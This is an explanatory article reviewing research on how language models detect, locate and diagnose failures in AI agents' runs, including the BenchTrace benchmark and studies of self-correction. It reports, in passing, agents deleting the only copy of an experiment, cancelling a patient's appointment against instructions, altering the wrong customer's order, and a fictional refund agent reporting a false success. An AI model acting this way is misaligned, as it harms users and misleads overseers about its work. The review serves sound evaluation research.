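# Can language models detect, locate and diagnose agent failures?

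## What it means to detect, locate and diagnose an agent's failure

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions and reading the results. It acts through tools, such as a search function, a payment system, a command line or a mouse and keyboard. A step is one action and the observation that follows, plus the model's stated reasoning if the system records it. A run is the full record of one attempt at a task; research papers also call it a trajectory, a trace, a transcript or an episode. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs from software repair, terminal work and bioinformatics. The software runs averaged 28 steps, the terminal runs averaged 33, and the longest run reached 200.

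When an agent's run may have failed, detection means deciding whether anything went wrong, localisation means finding the steps where it went wrong, and diagnosis means explaining why. Since people cannot read every run, researchers increasingly give these tasks to a second language model, known as a judge, and test how well it does them.

Most evaluations of agents record only a pass or a fail, which Rahman and colleagues call "a single bit". A careful evaluator determines the result by checking the state of the world rather than relying on the agent's own account. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Such a check can establish that a run failed, but not where it went wrong. The end of the run seldom shows this either. In 84.1%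 of the failed software and terminal runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, annotators had labelled the last step as correct.

Ordinary software alarms help little in detecting agent failures. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that a patient asks to keep an old appointment until a new one is certain. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot. Every tool call returns a success code, so a monitor that looks for error codes raises no alert. A passing result can also be misleading. One agent in Rahman and colleagues' collection deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space, and the run still counted as solved.

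### An invented run

The run below is fictional. A customer has sent back a pair of headphones, and an online shop's agent must refund the right sum.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the customer's request | Refund wanted for headphones, price $120, box opened |
| 2 | Searches the policy folder | Two files: "Refunds 2026" and "Refunds 2024 (superseded)" |
| 3 | Opens the 2024 file and decides that it applies | 20% fee on opened boxes |
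| 4 | Checks the delivery date | 12 days ago, within the limit |
| 5 | Checks the warehouse record | Headphones received, undamaged |
| 6 | Works out the refund | $120 less $24 is $96 |
| 7 | Pays $96 | Accepted; the system allows one refund per order |
| 8 | Adds a note to the order | Saved |
| 9 | Emails the customer | Sent |
| 10 | Reports that it has refunded the correct sum | Run ends |

The 2026 policy has no fee, so the shop owed $120. An automatic check of the database would mark the run as failed. The agent's closing message makes the run a false success, meaning a failed run in which the agent reports that it completed the task.

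Detection here means deciding that the run contains a failure, which is trivial given the result of the database check and much harder without it. Localisation means naming step 3. Diagnosis means saying what kind of failure it was and what caused it. In this run, the agent ignored a warning, the word "superseded" in the file list, and so applied rules that were no longer in force. Ignoring a warning and going round in a loop are both failure modes, which are named types of mistake that recur across runs.

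### First mistake, decisive step, cause and symptom

Step 3 is the first mistake, the earliest step that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at that point. Rahman and colleagues told their annotators to judge each step this way and not in hindsight. If the folder had held a single undated file, choosing it would have been reasonable, although the customer would have lost the same $24. The fault would then have been with whoever maintained the folder.

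The decisive step is the one after which the agent could no longer avoid the failure. In the refund run this is step 7. Until then the agent could still have opened the 2026 file and paid $120, but the system allows only one refund. The cause is an explanation rather than a step, in this case the overlooked label, and it is what a repair has to address. The symptom is the visible trace of the failure, here $96 in the database instead of $120. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines a "final failure symptom" in this sense and notes that it may surface well after the step where the error occurred.

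Papers use these words differently, so a reader comparing scores across them has to check which step each one counts as correct. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of agents. The paper calls a mistake decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would turn failure into success. If several mistakes qualify, it takes the earliest. Correcting step 3, 6 or 7 would have made the refund succeed, so the answer under this rule is step 3. *HPFA* (2026) has nearly the same rule but calls the chosen step the "root cause". *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) instead looks for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions can no longer produce the right final state. That is step 7, so a judge that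 answers "step 3" would be marked correct under the Who&When rule but wrong under this one.

Agents can recover from a first mistake, and they went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs in which Rahman and colleagues found one. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. It found a Who&When run whose existing label instead marked a failure that the coordinating agent had overcome by switching from a web-browsing helper to a file-reading one. The run failed only later, when the agent made up a file path.

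Symptoms are easier to blame than causes because they are conspicuous and tend to come last. In one run, the coordinating agent treated a PDF as downloaded when it was not, and planned accordingly. AgentRx, the diagnostic system that Barke and colleagues built, instead blamed a content-filter block much later in the run, at step 51, and so named the wrong type of failure. The labelling instructions in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) warn that "the terminal error is only a symptom".

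Some failures may have no decisive step. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs, and Naagarajan and Streif could confirm one by replay in only 66 of 596.

### Why one combined score is not enough

A reviewer can get one of the three answers right and another wrong. One reviewer of the refund run might know that it failed but wrongly blame step 7, where the money went out. Another might correctly pick step 3 but wrongly explain that the search tool had failed to return the current policy. A developer who trusted that explanation would try to fix a search tool that works. A third might correctly say that the agent relied on an outdated policy but place the error at step 6, where the fee first enters the sum.

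An end-to-end score, the share of runs on which a model gets detection, localisation and diagnosis all right, is zero for each of these reviewers. A combined score can also stay the same while its components change, as happened in *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Models had to find the faulty step in failed desktop-computer runs and assign the failure to one of 30 subtypes. Gemini 2.5 Pro got both right on 10.0% of 30 runs, whether it answered in one pass or could inspect individual steps with a tool. With the tool, however, exact localisation rose from 30.0% to 40.0%, while subtype accuracy fell from 20.0% to 16.7%. These are shifts of three runs and one run, too few to establish that the tool had an effect.

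In the larger sample of 144 runs, Claude 4.5 with the inspection tool named the exact step in 29.2% of cases and both the step and the subtype in 15.3%. It chose the right one of five broad categories in 61.1%, so here too the 15.3% alone would hide how often the model identified the general kind of failure.

Asking the questions one after another is not enough on its own, because a wrong answer to one spoils the next. A model that wrongly places the fault at step 7 will go on to explain step 7. Researchers avoid this by giving the model an oracle input, the correct answer to an earlier question, before asking the next. If the model is told that the fault lies in step 3, it only has to explain the fault, so its score reflects diagnosis alone. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) builds its benchmark around this method.

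### Who needs the answers

Developers need to detect, locate and diagnose an agent's failures in order to debug it. Much of that work is currently reading records of the agent's runs. The three experts who labelled the Who&When dataset for Zhang and colleagues each spent between 23 and 31 hours on 184 annotation tasks, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed 20 minutes or more for a typical run, or 62.5 hours for 170 runs.

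People who oversee agents need the answers for a different reason: some damage remains even after an agent corrects its final result. Wang and colleagues ran an agent three times on each of 32 small office tasks, such as refunds, and planted a faulty decision in most of the runs. When the agent learned only at the end that it had failed, the final result was correct in 99% of runs, up from 25% with no intervention. But half of the runs still contained an unsafe operation, such as a change to the wrong customer's order, which stays in the audit record. Adding a monitor that interrupted the agent mid-run raised the share of runs that were both correct and safe from 50.0% to 85.4%. Also telling the agent which faulty step came first raised it to 87.5%. That further gain was only two runs and could be chance, though the agent also needed fewer steps to recover. Timely detection therefore accounted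 for most of the improvement in this experiment. However, the planted faults were probably easier to find than natural ones, since the monitor caught all 72 without a false alarm.

The third user is the agent itself. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) popularised the idea that an agent can learn from a failed run by writing about it. After each attempt, an evaluator scores the run. A language model then reads the run and the score and writes a reflection, a short account of what went wrong and what to do differently. The agent keeps its reflections in a memory, which usually holds the last one to three, and reads them before trying again. The model's weights don't change. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, an agent with this memory completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 rounds of trial and error. *Reflexion* reports an improvement of 22 percentage points over the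 same agent without reflections.

They also wrote that useful reflection is difficult because it requires a good understanding of where the model made its mistakes, which is localisation, and a summary that the agent can act on, which is diagnosis. Detection was simple in their experiments. On ALFWorld, a rule could call for a reflection when the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 actions, and on a question-answering task the environment compared each answer with the correct one. The main results measured success on later attempts, not whether the reflections were true, so they don't show how often the agent improved for the reason it had written down.

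In the refund run, for example, a reviewer who blames step 7 might leave the lesson "check the sum before paying". On the next order, the agent would check its sum against the 2024 policy, find that it matched, and underpay again. The lesson "do not use a policy file marked as superseded" would have prevented the second underpayment.

### Accuracy, AUROC and kappa

Three measures recur in this research. One is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. A judge that classifies 80 of 100 runs correctly has an accuracy of 80%. Accuracy overstates a judge's ability when one answer is much more common than the other. Only 64 of the 660 runs in Naagarajan and Streif's main test set succeeded, so a judge that always answered "failed" would have been right 90% of the time. One judge they tried, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, called 99% of the runs failures.

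AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids that problem. For a detector that gives each run a suspicion score, it is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Suppose two failed runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two successful runs score 0.6 and 0.2. The failed run scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Mistral judge reached 0.433, no better than guessing, while a detector that Naagarajan and Streif built from the agent's internal activations reached 0.787.

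Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. If two people each label half of 100 runs as failures, they would agree on about 50 runs by chance. If they actually agree on 80, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. If each had labelled 90 runs as failures, chance would produce about 82 agreements, so agreeing on 80 would give a kappa slightly below 0.

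Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, affects every score for localisation and diagnosis, because the annotators' judgements serve as the correct answers. Rahman and colleagues' annotators reached 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one. Barke and colleagues report 0.89 on a sample of 30 runs, for three annotators who used the same fixed list of failure types. These levels of agreement are good, but a judge can still lose a point on some runs by giving the same answer as an annotator who was overruled.

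## Separating finding a mistake from fixing it in reasoning chains

Researchers separated finding a mistake from fixing it in reasoning chains before they began to separate detection, localisation and diagnosis in agents' runs. A reasoning chain is the series of written steps by which a language model works towards an answer. It is simpler than a run because the model calls no tools and changes nothing in the world. An experimenter can therefore delete a faulty step and let the model try again from there.

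*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could improve their reasoning just by rereading it. The models answered a question, reviewed their answer, and then used the review to answer again. On 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. Earlier work, including *Reflexion*, had reported gains from such loops, but it used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so right answers were never changed to wrong ones. With the same help, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. Without it, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers on GSM8K to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

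That left open whether a model could repair a mistake if it knew where the mistake was.

### Finding the first mistake

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tests finding and fixing separately. It introduces BIG-Bench Mistake, a collection of 2,186 reasoning chains generated by Google's PaLM 2. The model had to sort words alphabetically, track objects as people swapped them, deduce an order from clues, do multi-step arithmetic, or close a sequence of brackets. A chain can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. In one, the model sorts "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". It compares letters correctly for three steps, then leaves "hypochlorite" out of the order in step 4, but the word reappears in step 5 and the final answer is right.

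For four of the tasks, at least three people without special expertise read each chain and stopped at the first wrong step. Their agreement, on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was between 0.979 and 0.998. Rahman and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of only 0.73 on the first mistake in agents' runs, which suggests that the errors in these chains are more clear-cut. A program labelled most of the bracket chains.

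Five models then had to name the first wrong step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, averaging 39.8% accuracy across the tasks when it saw the whole chain and answered at once, and 52.9% when it gave a yes or no on each step in turn. PaLM 2 never got above 25%. Having GPT-4 reason in writing before each yes or no lowered its average to 43.4%, and its accuracy varied widely by task, with 90.7% on the swapped objects and 10.3% on deduction.

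Questioning the model step by step also raised false alarms. GPT-4's results on the bracket chains show the trade-off most clearly:

| How GPT-4 was asked | Clean chains it called clean | Faulty chains where it named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chain at once | 98.4% | 7.4% |
| Yes or no on each step | 78.6% | 40.8% |
| Written reasoning on each step | 13.8% | 43.9% |

Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra question gives the model another chance to report a mistake. If a model wrongly reports a mistake in 5% of correct steps, independently each time, it will flag 23% of five-step chains without mistakes and 71% of 24-step ones. Some of GPT-4's higher score under step-by-step questioning may therefore come from a greater tendency to report mistakes, which raises the score in a collection where most chains are faulty.

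The same imbalance makes it hard to beat a rule that labels every chain wrong. Tyen and colleagues tested whether a model's judgments of the steps could predict whether the final answer was wrong. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that are flagged. For each of four tasks, they had deliberately picked 255 chains with wrong answers and 45 with right ones, and they sampled the bracket chains in the same proportion. Labeling every chain wrong catches every wrong answer and is correct 85% of the time, which gives an F1 of 92 for wrong answers. The F1 for right answers is 0, so the average weighted by frequency is 78. GPT-4 beat that average in 10 of its 15 combinations of task and prompt, and PaLM 2 beat it once, by 0.3 points.

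### Fixing a mistake whose place is known

For the other half of the experiment, the researchers supplied the true location as an oracle input. The procedure ran as follows:

1. PaLM 2 writes a chain with its randomness setting at zero.
2. If the label says that the chain has no mistake, the chain stands. Otherwise the procedure deletes the faulty step and everything after it.
3. PaLM 2 writes that step again with randomness switched on, up to eight times, until it produces something different.
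4. PaLM 2 completes the chain with randomness off again.

As a comparison, they ran the same procedure with locations chosen at random.

| Task | Average steps | Wrong answers put right: true location | Wrong answers put right: random location | Right answers spoiled: true location | Right answers spoiled: random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
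| Swapped objects | 5.4 | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Deduction | 8.3 | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Brackets | 24.5 | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Using the true location of the mistake helped on every task. The rates at which right answers became wrong are uncertain, since most tasks had only 45 chains with right answers, and 11.1% of those is five chains. These losses still matter in practice because they can outweigh the gains when a model is already accurate. On the swapped-objects task, a model that started at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, but one that started at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The method would lower accuracy for any model that started above about 87%.

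Tyen and colleagues simulated locators that were sometimes wrong and found that the procedure began to help on most tasks once the location was right 60% to 70% of the time. None of the five models was that accurate on average. A small classifier that they trained on four tasks and tested on the fifth usually did better than prompting PaLM 2, but its accuracy never exceeded 38%.

### Was finding really the bottleneck?

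Tyen and colleagues inferred that finding mistakes was the main obstacle to self-correction and that the ability to correct them was robust. The comparison with random locations supports the view that location matters, but the claim about correction is weaker. Even when given the true location of the mistake, PaLM 2 failed to correct 56% to 82% of the wrong answers, depending on the task.

It is also debatable whether PaLM 2 was correcting anything. It was given only the correct steps before the error, without the faulty step or a description of what was wrong, and continued from there. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, call the result "perhaps unsurprising" because continuing from a correct start takes only the abilities the model needed to write the chain in the first place. A fresh attempt can also succeed by luck.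 Random locations brought roughly half the benefit of true ones on four of the five tasks, though not all of that is luck, because a random cut in a short chain will often fall on or before the mistake and so remove it.

The procedure used the label to decide both where to cut a chain and which chains to leave alone, so the label supplied detection as well as location. The random draws could also be "no mistake", so comparing against them does not fully separate the value of knowing where a mistake is from the value of knowing that there is one.

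Models that detect more of their errors also don't necessarily correct more of them. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave models their own wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of them as wrong but corrected only 27% when asked to check its work. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and corrected 29%, presumably because checking led it to solve the problem afresh. Hints about the error's location lowered these correction rates to 16% and 13%, respectively, but the hints were the models' own guesses and may have pointed to the wrong step. The hints didn't appear to hurt DeepSeek, the third model, which corrected eight of 30 errors with them and five without.

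It is uncertain how much of this carries over to agents. Tyen and colleagues chose artificial tasks because the errors in them are unambiguous. The reasoning chains in their study averaged between 5 and 25 steps, while the agent runs that Rahman and colleagues studied averaged about 30. Cutting back to an earlier step is also harder when steps have effects outside the text. In the refund run, for example, deleting step 3 from the record would not bring back the customer's only refund.

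### Locating errors with the solution in hand

The scores from 2023 are out of date. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reused the bracket task to test newer models. GPT-4o answered 8% of the 200 questions correctly, whereas o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before they answer, reached 55% and 56%. Those two models date from early 2025 and are now old too.

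Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested whether models pick the wrong step as the error only because they do not know the right solution, by showing them that solution. The test used 1,002 wrong solutions to school problems and 2,077 to harder competition-style ones. Every solution contained an error, so the models only had to name the first wrong step.

On the school problems, GPT-4o identified the right step in 54.5% of cases without the reference solution and 63.6% with it. On the harder set, the figures were 39.3% and 43.7%. Random guessing would score 18.3% on the school problems and 9.5% on the harder set, so "cannot" in the title is too strong. But GPT-4o still misplaced more than a third of the errors in each set when it was given the correct solution, so it must lack something other than the answer.

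The task is difficult partly because the model has to match two solutions that take different approaches. In one example, the wrong solution takes six steps and introduces an unknown *x*, while the reference solution takes three and doesn't. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model first rewrite the wrong solution, keeping its approach and changing only what was needed to make it correct. With the corrected version as a guide, GPT-4o reached 49.4% on the harder problems, and Llama 3.1 405B rose from 39.5% to 47.9%.

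Rewriting lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model tuned to solve mathematics problems. On the school problems, its accuracy was 45.0% with no help, 30.4% with the reference solution and 19.1% with its own rewrite. The model often kept the first error and then made up later steps to reach the correct final answer. In one such case, it could solve that step when given the problem afresh. Across all the models, the ability to solve a problem was a poor predictor of whether a model would find the error in someone else's attempt. This supports Tyen and colleagues' view that finding mistakes is a separate skill.

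When the models put an error in the wrong place and it came from misunderstanding the question, they tended to place it much later than it occurred, where its consequences had begun to show. AgentRx made the same kind of mistake in the run with the missing PDF.

### Locating one's own errors

Samanta and colleagues told eight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, that their final answer was wrong and asked them to find the first faulty step in their own reasoning chains. When the chain was a numbered list of single steps, the models cut the chain early enough to remove the first error in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. When the same text was unnumbered and the models had to quote the faulty passage, the range was 17% to 67%. A consensus of three Claude models determined where the first error was, and all three agreed on 68% of chains, so the comparison between formats is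 more reliable than the percentages.

One of their examples shows how cutting a reasoning chain too late can leave the mistake in place. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model chose a wrong method in step 3 while finding the distance between two parallel lines. When told that its answer was wrong, it identified step 4 as the mistake, restarted from there with the same wrong method, and got another wrong answer. It switched methods and got the correct distance, 7, only when it identified step 3 as the mistake.

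When nobody told the models that an answer was wrong, the loop corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and spoiled 3.9% of the initially right ones. This is compatible with the worse result that Huang and colleagues found in 2023, because at those average rates the loop would still lower the score of any model that starts above roughly 73%, and GPT-4 started at 95.5% in their tests. Other work also qualifies the claim that models cannot correct themselves. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a critical survey, links success to reliable outside feedback and to large-scale fine-tuning. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that every model tested, from 7 to 671 billion parameters, could sometimes recover from errors the experimenters planted in its reasoning, although all but DeepSeek R1 still lost a meaningful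 amount of accuracy.

The same group has since used self-localisation to train models. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), a model names the first faulty step in one of its failed attempts, returns to the point just before it and writes four new continuations. Training then reinforces the more successful ones. On programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model learned two to three times faster this way than when it returned to a random step, so its guesses about its own errors were informative.

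The guesses were still often wrong. In chains of about 17 steps, only around half fell at or before the step that Claude Opus 4.5 identified as the first error. This standard is lenient, since a model that always guessed step 1 would meet it every time. When the guess was early enough, at least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases, compared with 16.3% when the guess was too late and the model kept the error. Some of this gap may arise because easier problems are easier both to diagnose and to fix. Samanta and colleagues call the quality of localisation "the active bottleneck", much as Tyen and colleagues did three years earlier. But even when the model restarted from before the error, all four continuations failed in 71.3% of cases, so on these problems locating the error would usually not have been enough for the model to fix it.

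## How BenchTrace asks the three questions separately

BenchTrace, released by Huang, Cheng and colleagues in May 2026, tells a model the true location of an agent's failure to see whether it can explain what went wrong. Tyen and colleagues used a similar method when they told a model where its mistake was to see whether it could fix it. BenchTrace separately tests whether the model can notice and locate the failure without that help. This part of the benchmark is called the reflection test, and in it the model only reads records of finished runs. Another part tests whether agents avoid repeating earlier failures.

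### The runs

The benchmark contains 1,821 runs from six environments, four of which are simulated worlds. Jericho, from *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019), is a collection of text adventures that the player moves through by typing commands. ALFWorld is the set of household tasks that Shinn and colleagues used to test Reflexion. In BabyAI, the agent follows short instructions in a grid of rooms. In *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), the agent carries out school-level experiments, such as finding the conductivity of an unknown material.

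The other two environments come from *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and require the agent to remember earlier decisions. In bundled web shopping, each purchase must fit the previous ones, so an agent that has bought a 75-inch television can choose a 70-inch stand but not a 50-inch one. In group travel planning, five to eight people join an existing trip one by one and make requests such as a hotel rated at least two levels above Rebecca's.

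Huang, Cheng and colleagues collected runs from several models and kinds of agent, and people guided some rounds of the collection. A single agent runs into only some of the possible failures. In ALFWorld, one agent based on the model Qwen3-32B had 239 labelled failures, while the full collection has 1,011. The difference was much smaller in group travel planning, where the figures were 206 and 232.

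The environments differ greatly in difficulty. Before filtering, the agents won none of the Jericho games but fully solved 41.8% of the travel tasks. The researchers then used simple rules to find runs with signs of failure, such as an action repeated in the same room. Every run in the final collection contains at least one labelled failure.

### The labels

The same kind of rules produced a draft list of failures for each run. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then independently revised the draft, correcting entries, removing false alarms and adding failures the rules had missed. For each failure, they recorded a failure mode, a range of steps and the cause, including what the agent should have done instead.

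They also marked each failure as core or marginal. A core failure directly stopped the agent's progress, and fixing it alone would probably have let the agent get much further in the task. They could mark at most three core failures per run and were instructed to favour early ones. A failure was marginal if the agent recovered from it, if it had little effect, or if it resulted from a core failure. In the refund run, step 3 would be core, while the wrong sum in step 6 and the payment in step 7 would be marginal because they resulted from it.

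Human experts settled the annotating models' disagreements about core failures, including where each one occurred, what caused it and whether it was core. The marginal failures keep the labels the models gave them. If no run has more than three core failures, at least 3,192 of the 8,655 labelled failures are marginal. But only core failures have a written diagnosis, so only they can supply the correct answer when a model has to explain a failure.

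The two annotators often disagreed before the experts stepped in:

| Environment | Agreement on location (F1) | Agreement on failure mode (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Jericho | 0.645 | 0.297 |
| ALFWorld | 0.732 | 0.403 |
| BabyAI | 0.525 | 0.230 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.506 | 0.525 |
| Bundled web shopping | 0.714 | 0.641 |
| Group travel planning | 0.533 | 0.433 |

For location, the researchers paired failures from the two annotators' lists if their step ranges overlapped by at least half. F1 is twice the number of pairs divided by the total number of failures on both lists. If one annotator lists three failures, the other lists two, and one pair matches, F1 is 2/5, or 0.4. For ScienceWorld, F1 was 0.506, so only about half of the listed failures had a counterpart. The comparison covers only failures that both annotators considered core, so it leaves out disagreements about which failures mattered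 most.

Agreement on failure modes was moderate only in web shopping and minimal in Jericho and BabyAI. These labels follow a rule of thumb in *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, a review of statistical methods, under which a kappa of 0.21 to 0.39 is minimal, 0.40 to 0.59 is weak and 0.60 to 0.79 is moderate. Huang, Cheng and colleagues describe the agreement as generally high, which is too generous for failure modes. They attribute the low agreement in Jericho and BabyAI to longer and more complex lists of failure modes. Barke and colleagues' human annotators, who also worked from a fixed list, agreed far more closely.

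The final labels should be better than these figures suggest, because experts resolved the conflicts. But both annotators started from the same draft. If both left an error in it uncorrected, their agreement would rise and the experts would have no conflict to resolve.

### Three classes of failure

BenchTrace sorts failures into three classes. System failures involve the constraints of the environment or its interface, as when an agent sends an empty command. Strategy failures are flaws in planning, such as walking in circles. Operation failures are wrong individual actions, such as trying to open a door with the wrong key. Each environment has its own list of failure modes within these classes. The list for Jericho also specifies which steps a label should cover:

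| Class | Failure mode | Steps that the label covers |
|---|---|---|
| System | Format: the agent sends a malformed command | The step with that command |
| Strategy | Loop: it repeats the same action in the same room without progress | The whole loop |
| Strategy | Inefficient route: it takes more than twice as many steps between two milestones as a reference solution | From one milestone to the next |
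| Strategy | Unexplored direction: it never tries an exit that the game has mentioned | From the first missed chance to the end of the run |
| Operation | Feedback blindness: it repeats an action that the game has rejected | The first repetition |
| Operation | Perception error: it enters the right room but never tries the right action | The step where it enters |
| Operation | Decision error: it tries the right action at the wrong time, or on the wrong object | The step of that attempt |

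The system and operation failures in this list each occupy a single step, while an unexplored direction can take up most of a run. This difference in length strongly affects the localisation scores.

### Detection: is there room for improvement?

For each question, the model receives the full record of the run. In Jericho, the record contains 110 steps, each with the game's text and the agent's inventory and command. It also includes the final score and the maximum possible score.

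The detection question is "Does this agent's performance have room for improvement?" The model answers yes or no and is scored on accuracy. The question covers more than failed runs, since an agent can complete a task inefficiently.

Whether a run failed is also easy to tell in Jericho, from a final score well below the maximum. Since every run in the collection contains a labelled failure, a model that always answered yes would apparently be right every time. The question therefore tests whether a model overlooks failures, but not whether it raises false alarms.

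### Localisation: which steps matter most?

Next, the model names up to three ranges of steps where better behaviour would most improve the agent's performance. The metric is Jaccard similarity, the number of steps in both the true range and the guess, divided by the number of steps in either:

J = |truth ∩ guess| / |truth ∪ guess|

Suppose the true range is steps 20 to 29 and the model answers 24 to 33. The ranges share six steps (24 to 29) and together cover fourteen (20 to 33), so the similarity is 6/14, or 0.43. The end-to-end score counts a location as correct only if the similarity is at least 0.6, so this answer is marked incorrect even though it includes six of the ten steps in the true range.

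| True range | Guess | Steps in both | Steps in either | Jaccard | Passes at 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 22–31 | 8 | 12 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 20–29 | 24–33 | 6 | 14 | 0.43 | No |
| 20–29 | 20–35 | 10 | 16 | 0.63 | Yes |
| 20–29 | 20 only | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | No |
| 20 only | 20–21 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | No |

A guess of the right length passes only if it is off by at most a quarter of that length, which allows two steps for a ten-step failure. A one-step failure must be located exactly, because adding one neighbouring step halves the similarity. In the refund run, a reviewer might reasonably answer "steps 2 to 3", since the word "superseded" appears in step 2 and the agent ignores it in step 3. If the label is step 3 alone, that answer scores 0.5 and fails.

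Computer vision has the same problem with small objects. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection* that moving a box diagonally by one pixel reduces its overlap with a 6-by-6-pixel object to 0.53, but only to 0.90 with a 36-by-36-pixel object.

Long labels have the opposite effect. If an agent in Jericho first ignores an important exit at step 30 of a run numbered from 0 to 109, the labelling rule counts all 80 steps from 30 to the end as the failure. A model that answers "step 30" has found the moment when the agent should have acted differently, but its similarity is 1/80, or about 0.01. A model that labels the entire run a failure scores 80/110, or about 0.73, and passes.

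The question leaves out these labelling rules. Its sample answer contains ranges of 16 and 11 steps, which might encourage a model to give a broad range where the label is a single step. Some of the localisation errors in BenchTrace may therefore reflect different ideas of where a failure begins and ends. The standard for agreement between annotators was looser, since an overlap of 0.5 was enough to count as a match. Ranges of 20–29 and 23–32, which have an overlap of 0.54, would count as a match between annotators but a miss for the model.

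### Diagnosis: what went wrong there?

For the last question, the prompt gives the true range of steps and states that the agent performed poorly in them. The model has to write one sentence on what went wrong and choose a failure mode from the list, or "unknown" if none fits.

The failure mode is hard to score fairly because the model is given looser definitions than the annotators used. The annotators defined a decision error in Jericho as trying the right action at the wrong time or on the wrong object, while the model gets only the description that the agent "made a logically incorrect decision". If an agent carries a lamp into a dark cellar and never lights it, the annotators' definition makes this a perception error, because the agent was in the right room and never tried the right action. A model could easily label it a decision error.

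The one-sentence explanation allows more nuance. A judge compares it with the reference diagnosis and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points. For the refund run, the scoring might look like this:

- "The agent applied the superseded 2024 policy instead of the current one" names the cause and earns 2 points.
- "The agent charged a fee that it should not have charged" is in the right area but misses the cause, so it earns 1.
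- "The search tool failed to find the current policy" describes a different failure and earns 0.

BenchTrace divides the points by two, so scores run from 0 to 1. An average of 0.5 can mean that half the explanations were right and half wrong, or that all were partly right. A diagnosis counts towards the end-to-end score only if it correctly identifies the underlying failure, so a partly right one presumably does not count.

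The diagnosis question is also slightly narrower than the grading. BenchTrace asks the model only what went wrong, but the reference diagnosis includes what the agent should have done, and the judge's instructions mention a missing correct action as a reason to give only 1 point. A model that answers exactly what it was asked could lose a point for leaving out the correct action.

### Two ways of adding up the answers

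Huang, Cheng and colleagues score the answers in two ways. In one, they score each question alone and give the model the true range as input for diagnosis. In the other, they take the questions in order and drop a run at the first wrong answer. The end-to-end score is the share of runs that remain after the third question, and it was below 30% for both models in the study.

Suppose that a model detects failures in 95% of runs, locates them in 50% and diagnoses them in 60% when each question is scored alone. These rates are invented. Of 1,000 runs, 950 pass the first question, 475 of those pass the second, and 285 of those pass the third:

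0.95 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.285

The calculation assumes that success on one question is independent of success on the others. In practice, a run with an obvious mistake may be easy to locate and to diagnose, while a subtle one defeats the model on both. The general formula uses conditional rates:

P(all correct) = P(detected) × P(located, given detected) × P(diagnosed, given detected and located)

The separate scores don't determine these conditional rates. If the model detected and diagnosed every failure that it located, the end-to-end score would be 50%. If its errors on the three tasks overlapped as little as possible, the score would be 5%. An end-to-end score therefore has to be measured run by run, and multiplying the three separate scores gives only a rough estimate.

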